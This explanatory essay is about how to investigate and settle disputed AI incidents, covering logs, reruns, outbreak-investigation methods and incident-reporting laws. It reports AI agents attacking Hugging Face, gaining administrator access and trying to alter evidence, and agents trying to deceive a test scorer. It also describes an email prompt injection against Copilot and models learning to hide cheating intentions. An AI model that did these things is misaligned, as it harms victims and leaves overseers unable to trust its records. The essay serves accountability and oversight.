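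The number of victims is a poor guide to how long people will argue over the cause of a disaster. Few people died at Sverdlovsk, but Chernobyl killed even fewer in its first months, about 30, and COVID-19 killed millions in every part of the world without anyone settling its origin. Distance and a lack of pictures reduce attention, and the Hmong lived in mountains far from most reporters. *Uneven patterns of cross-border media coverage following natural disasters* finds that foreign media favour sudden disasters with striking images, such as earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, over floods and droughts. Videos from Ghouta must have drawn attention in the same way.

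The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Sverdlovsk and yellow rain are famous because the disputes over them lasted so long, and Chernobyl and Ghouta make useful comparisons because governments acted quickly. A denial that succeeded completely would not appear at all, since nobody would know there had been a disaster. The number of possible explanations adds to the difficulty. In three of the seven cases (Chernobyl, the weapon used at Ghouta and Hugging Face), decisive evidence was available within a month. A factor present in three cases at random would match exactly those three with probability

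1 ÷ C(7,3) = 1/35

or about 3%. But the argument above considers eight factors, five that lengthen disputes and three that shorten them. If they were independent, the chance that at least one would match by luck is 1 − (34/35)⁸, or about one in five. A fairer test would take every alleged incident from a fixed period and record who had access to the evidence before looking at how long the dispute lasted.

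Comparing questions within the same case avoids some of these problems, because the hostility, the victims and the type of disaster stay the same. Outsiders had samples of yellow rain and could identify the spots within 19 months of the charge, but they couldn't reach the villages in Laos, and nobody has established what made people there ill. Fallout revealed the Chernobyl accident within two days, but the IAEA's advisers did not fully acknowledge the fault in the control rods until 1992. Hugging Face's log helped to settle whose agents had attacked it, but why they did it remains uncertain because the evidence on that question came mainly from OpenAI.

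In each of these cases, people agreed sooner on the question that outsiders could check. The other questions were also inherently harder, since explaining why something happened is usually more difficult than showing that it did. Access to evidence is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

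## What would settle a disputed AI failure

To settle a dispute over an AI failure, investigators have to establish whether the event happened, which system acted, whose instructions and settings it was working under, and whether it would behave that way again. Each answer depends on different records.

| What has to be established | Main evidence | Who usually holds it | How it can be lost or altered |
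|---|---|---|---|
| The event occurred | Network and server records | The victim | The victim never switched logging on, or the intruder deleted entries |
| Which system acted | The exact model version, account records | The developer | The developer updates or withdraws the model |
| Instructions and settings | Prompts, tool records, safeguard settings | The developer and the business using the agent | Logs expire, or the agent alters them |
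| Whether the behaviour recurs | A preserved copy of the model, logs of comparable runs | The developer | The developer deletes the model, or nobody can rebuild the conditions |

The victim's own records are the best evidence that an attack happened, because the developer of the suspected system can't edit them. But the victim may not have kept any. In 2023 the US State Department used extra logs it had paid Microsoft for to discover that Chinese hackers were reading its email. Customers on cheaper licences didn't get those logs.

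A server address may show which company's machines took part in an attack, but not which model was running on them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) argue in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that investigators need "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties a piece of behaviour to the model version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. Without such a record, an outsider who tests the model a month later has to assume that the developer hasn't changed it.

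Besides the user's request, an AI agent receives a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer or the business that deployed it) and reads emails, web pages and files that may contain instructions of their own. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by hiding commands in an email. Public notices described the flaw but left out the logs, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

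Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report name the exact model version and the tools the agent was using. Developers should also keep complete logs of the inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, and a record of changes between versions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that a report should describe the whole sequence of steps that led to the incident and how much the agent could do without a person's approval. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to collect and store all of this efficiently.

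### How the evidence disappears

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank AI evidence by how quickly it disappears. A chip may overwrite the model's working memory within a single request. The full text the model received usually disappears when the request ends, unless someone logged it. Server logs and an agent's saved notes last longer. The most durable records are the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its training data. These are often the best evidence of why a model misbehaved, but usually only the developer has them.

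In one invented case, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer can trace the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm can compare prompts, documents and tool records, and reach a conclusion with medium confidence. A regulator sees only the harmful outputs and a model that has since changed, so it can show that the harm was systematic but not what caused it. The three could write different reports even if all of them are competent and honest.

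Logs can also expire before anyone asks for them. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered agreements to approved customers under which the companies stored nothing by default. A victim who took six weeks to trace a break-in to an AI agent might find that the developer had already deleted the session. Storing everything indefinitely would reduce users' privacy. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money.

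The agents under investigation may be able to tamper with the evidence too. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI copied the message board used in the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues report that by 19 July agents had obtained administrator permissions on the machines hosting it, so they could have deleted or edited messages. The investigators found failed attempts to do this, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

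The transcripts also had ordinary gaps. They didn't give the time of each action, and many were missing small parts, partly because the agents' working environments had restarted. To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other investigators could repeat this check with little effort whenever two sets of records cover the same events.

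### Reruns, stated reasons and open models

If the developer has kept the model, investigators can run it again, but the same input may not produce the same behaviour. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of an agent called OpenClaw, identified this variation as a basic limit on reconstructing what an agent did.

Suppose that an agent attacks an outside company in 1% of runs. The probability that 100 reruns would show no attack at all is

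0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so a developer that reran the task 100 times without trouble would have shown very little. About 300 clean reruns would bring the probability below 5%. Meanwhile, a developer that launched 20,000 such agents should expect about 200 attacks. Even a large number of reruns could mislead if each agent worked alone, because in the Hugging Face case hundreds of agents were encouraging and helping one another.

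After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved. This was a sensible precaution and probably preserved the model for later study, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the behaviour would recur.

Many models write out their reasoning as they work, but this text is imperfect evidence of motive because it doesn't always reflect what produced the model's actions. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that developers who penalise a model for writing about cheating can teach it to hide the intention, so a developer may spoil this evidence without meaning to.

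A stronger test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they wrongly believed the test's scorer would read their transcripts. If so, telling a new group of agents that the scorer checked only their answers should make most of them submit the answers they had. If they attacked just as often, that belief probably wasn't the cause. The experiment would need a well-isolated copy of the whole setup, including the model.

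Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave no logs with the developer. An investigator would need the computer that ran the model, or at least the victim's records. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) analyses the traces that three programs for running models locally, Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, leave on a computer. A careful attacker could erase these traces by wiping the disk. The published weights remain available, though, so anyone can test whether the behaviour recurs. The test would be less useful if the attacker had retrained the model first.

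### Comparing incident logs with ordinary ones

Investigators often find something suspicious in the logs of an incident, but it is weak evidence if it also appears often when nothing has gone wrong.

Suppose that investigators want to know whether a particular agent joined an attack, but the end of its log is missing. In the surviving part, the agent searches through other agents' files. The investigators find the same pattern in 9 of 10 logs from agents known to have taken part, which sounds damning. Then they check ten ordinary logs and find it in six. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The likelihood ratio is

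0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5

If the odds that the agent took part were even beforehand, they are now 1.5 to 1, a probability of only 60%. Now suppose instead that the pattern appears in just 1 of 100 ordinary logs. The ratio becomes

0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90

and even odds rise to 90 to 1, or about 99%. The incident logs are the same in both calculations, so no amount of further study of them would have revealed the difference.

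The figure of 99% is still too high, because one case in 100 is a rough estimate. If the true rate in ordinary logs were 4%, a sample of 100 would contain no more than one case about 9% of the time. At that rate, the ratio would be 22.5 and the probability about 96%. The starting odds matter more. If only one agent in 20 had joined the attack, a ratio of 90 would raise the probability from 5% to about 83%.

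The ordinary logs also have to come from comparable work. An agent with an impossible task may search other agents' files much more often than a customer's coding assistant. Using the assistant's logs as controls would make the pattern look more suspicious than it is. The yellow rain investigation had a similar problem because most of its few control samples came from a different season.

### What carries over from outbreak investigations

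The Canadian physician Peter Barss, in *Epidemic Field Investigation*, proposed in 1992 that investigators treat an alleged chemical or biological attack like any other outbreak of disease. He divided the work into 11 steps:

1. A government makes an official request for an investigation.
2. The UN Secretary-General decides whether to investigate, preferably within 24 hours, and sends a team within another 48.
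3. The Secretary-General chooses neutral specialists, including an epidemiologist.
4. The team prepares its questionnaire, equipment and laboratories.
5. It defines what counts as a case and checks whether there are more cases than normal.
6. It takes samples from patients and from similar people who weren't exposed.
7. It takes samples from the site and from similar places nobody attacked.
8. It analyses cases by time, place and person, and compares how often exposed and unexposed people fell ill.
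9. It goes back for any information it still needs.
10. It writes a report that can survive scrutiny by other scientists.
11. Governments act to stop the harm and prevent more.

The fifth step is easy to skip. Barss warns that leaders who assume an attack has taken place may send chemical or military experts only to identify the weapon, when they first need someone to find out whether there was one. People investigating an AI incident can make the same mistake by asking how a model came to deceive people before checking that it did. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend keeping open the possibility that nobody attacked or corrupted the system and that it produced a harmful result while working normally.

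The comparison in the eighth step also works well for AI incidents. In an outbreak, the attack rate is the share of a group that falls ill. For AI agents, it would be the share that misbehaved when given a certain task. The outside investigators couldn't estimate this rate from the transcripts OpenAI selected for them, but they could have estimated it from a random sample of all the agents launched that week.

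Barss also wants samples collected in triplicate, kept in sealed containers and analysed by more than one laboratory. This is easier with logs than with blood, because every copy is identical and a cryptographic hash (a short code calculated from a file) will reveal any later change. But a hash can't show that the log was accurate when someone first copied it, and two teams may make the same errors if they use the same AI model to read the logs.

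Some specialists have recommended adding a known amount of the suspected poison to a few samples to check that the laboratories can find it. Barss notes that carrying chemical weapons into the field for this would be difficult, and that investigators in the Middle East mostly don't seem to have done it. With logs, an investigator could easily insert faked transcripts and see whether the analysts, human or AI, notice them. This test would have given Wijk and colleagues some idea of how far they could trust the model that read their transcripts.

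Other steps in a medical investigation don't carry over to AI. A human body can keep traces of a poison for weeks whether or not anyone planned to collect them, but an AI system keeps only what its operators arranged to save. A doctor can interview a patient again, whereas a model asked about an earlier session may have no record of it and may give a made-up explanation. But investigators can put a model back into the situation that caused the problem, which a doctor could not ethically do to a patient.

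UN investigators also need the consent of the country they want to visit. Investigators of an AI incident usually need the consent of a company instead, which a government can override by law.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report certain AI incidents. The EU's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed most of them to December 2027 or August 2028. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for these reports.

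California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

| Rule | What must be reported | How fast | Must evidence be kept? | Can an outsider inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Automatic logs, at least six months | National authorities can |
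| EU AI Act and code of practice, most capable models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Within 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | Incident documentation, five years | The AI Office can request documents and test models |
| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | No general duty to keep incident logs | No outside investigator |
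| New York RAISE Act | Broadly similar incidents | Within 72 hours | No general duty to keep incident logs | No outside investigator |
| US–China channel | Not yet specified | "Promptly" | No duty announced | No |

The European rules do the most to preserve evidence. As Dehghantanha and Homayoun summarise them, high-risk systems must record events automatically, in enough detail to reconstruct how the system worked. A business that uses such a system and discovers a serious incident must tell the provider and the authorities. Under Article 73, the provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

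A 2025 draft of the EU code, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, asked developers of the most capable models to provide the chain of events behind an incident and a root cause analysis. The final version kept both. But the developer still writes the analysis, and Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU hadn't explained how to conduct one or what information to base it on.

California defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so it would probably have been reportable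 only under that last category. The agents did try to deceive the scorer, but they did so during a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception, and lawyers could argue about whether that meets the definition.

California also keeps the reports confidential and will publish only an anonymised annual summary. The reports may help officials spot a pattern, but outsiders won't be able to use them to settle a dispute about a particular company.

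Short reporting deadlines wouldn't have made much difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility two days after its alert, sooner than California's or New York's ordinary deadline would have required. Its more serious failure was that for weeks nobody recognised what the earlier warning signs meant, and a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can't fix that.

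### The channel between the United States and China

The channel followed long and difficult diplomacy. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The two governments revived the idea in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both. They agreed to set up the channel in September, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

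The US and Chinese statements used different names for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a channel for "SI incidents", meaning super intelligence, and the Chinese government on one for "AI incidents". Neither government had said when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

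In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China alert channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the channel was still under development on 12 November.

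A government can pass on a warning only if it knows about the incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said the US and China would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country.

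Suppose an American company's agent shut down a Chinese hospital. The hospital would have records of the attack, and the company would have records of the agent's actions. A warning from Washington might keep the Chinese government from treating an accident as a deliberate attack, but Beijing would have only Washington's word that it was an accident. To settle the matter, both sides would have to compare records, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did when they matched the stolen credentials. They could start with a few details, such as times and account names, without handing over a model or a full set of logs. Neither government has announced such an arrangement. The Biological Weapons Convention left the same gap, because its members promised to consult one another but nobody gained the right to examine the evidence.

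### Who should investigate

Several American bills would give the government a larger role in investigating AI incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members proposed in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). It would also require companies to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) is meant to improve the tracking of safety and security incidents.

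In November, DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026) reported a proposal for such a board. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes Senator Edward Markey's proposal for a five-member board that could demand evidence and would have to publish its findings. The board would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and collect voluntary, anonymised reports of near misses, but it wouldn't regulate companies.

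The obvious model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes in the United States. It can demand records but doesn't write rules or punish anyone, and its conclusions about cause can't be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked for "NTSB-level access" to AI companies, required by law if they wouldn't grant it voluntarily.

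An earlier American panel showed that an outside inquiry can help correct a company's account even without the power to demand evidence. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board reported on the theft of email from the State Department and others, and found that Microsoft had left an inaccurate account of the theft's likely cause uncorrected for months. Microsoft corrected it only after the board's repeated questions, as the board was finishing its work. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

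Companies can reasonably object that logs contain trade secrets, such as details of how they train their models. The Hugging Face inquiry suggests that this is more a reason to limit what investigators publish than what they see. Wijk and colleagues quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report to OpenAI, which allowed them to publish only thirty. They had to paraphrase others, but that doesn't seem to have stopped them from disagreeing with OpenAI about motive. The arrangement's weakness was that the company under investigation decided what was secret. A board could make that decision instead and let the company appeal.

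Security is a more serious objection. The logs of an AI attack may contain stolen passwords, private data and working methods for breaking into other systems, so an archive of them would attract thieves and foreign spies. Investigators could reduce the risk by working on the company's premises and withholding technical details until the affected organisations had repaired their systems. Some information might still have to stay secret, which would leave the public relying on the board's judgement. But a board that didn't build the model would have less reason than its developer to hide an embarrassing cause.

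Fear of blame can discourage companies from reporting incidents or inviting investigators in. Wijk and colleagues admitted that they had this in mind when negotiating the wording of their report and that it influenced some of their decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with legal powers would depend less on a company's goodwill, but the company might then keep fewer records unless the law also required them.

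Investigators can also blame the wrong cause if they have to give a complete answer too soon. According to The Decoder, METR suggests that narrower inquiries could give people the basic facts before a full inquiry is finished. Investigators could then report what happened and which model was involved without guessing at the cause. Haig, by contrast, named the poison in yellow rain before anyone had confirmed the laboratory result.

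A board would also need its own money and tools. The Hugging Face investigators had to rely on free access to OpenAI's model to read the logs. A public investigator could use a model from a different developer and have people check a random sample of the model's work.

The power to demand evidence is of little use if the evidence no longer exists. Ordering a company to preserve its logs and a copy of the model as soon as someone makes a credible complaint may therefore be the most urgent power, as well as the simplest. If the complaint turns out to be wrong, the company has used some storage space and put its users' privacy at some extra risk, so even weak evidence should be enough to justify the order.
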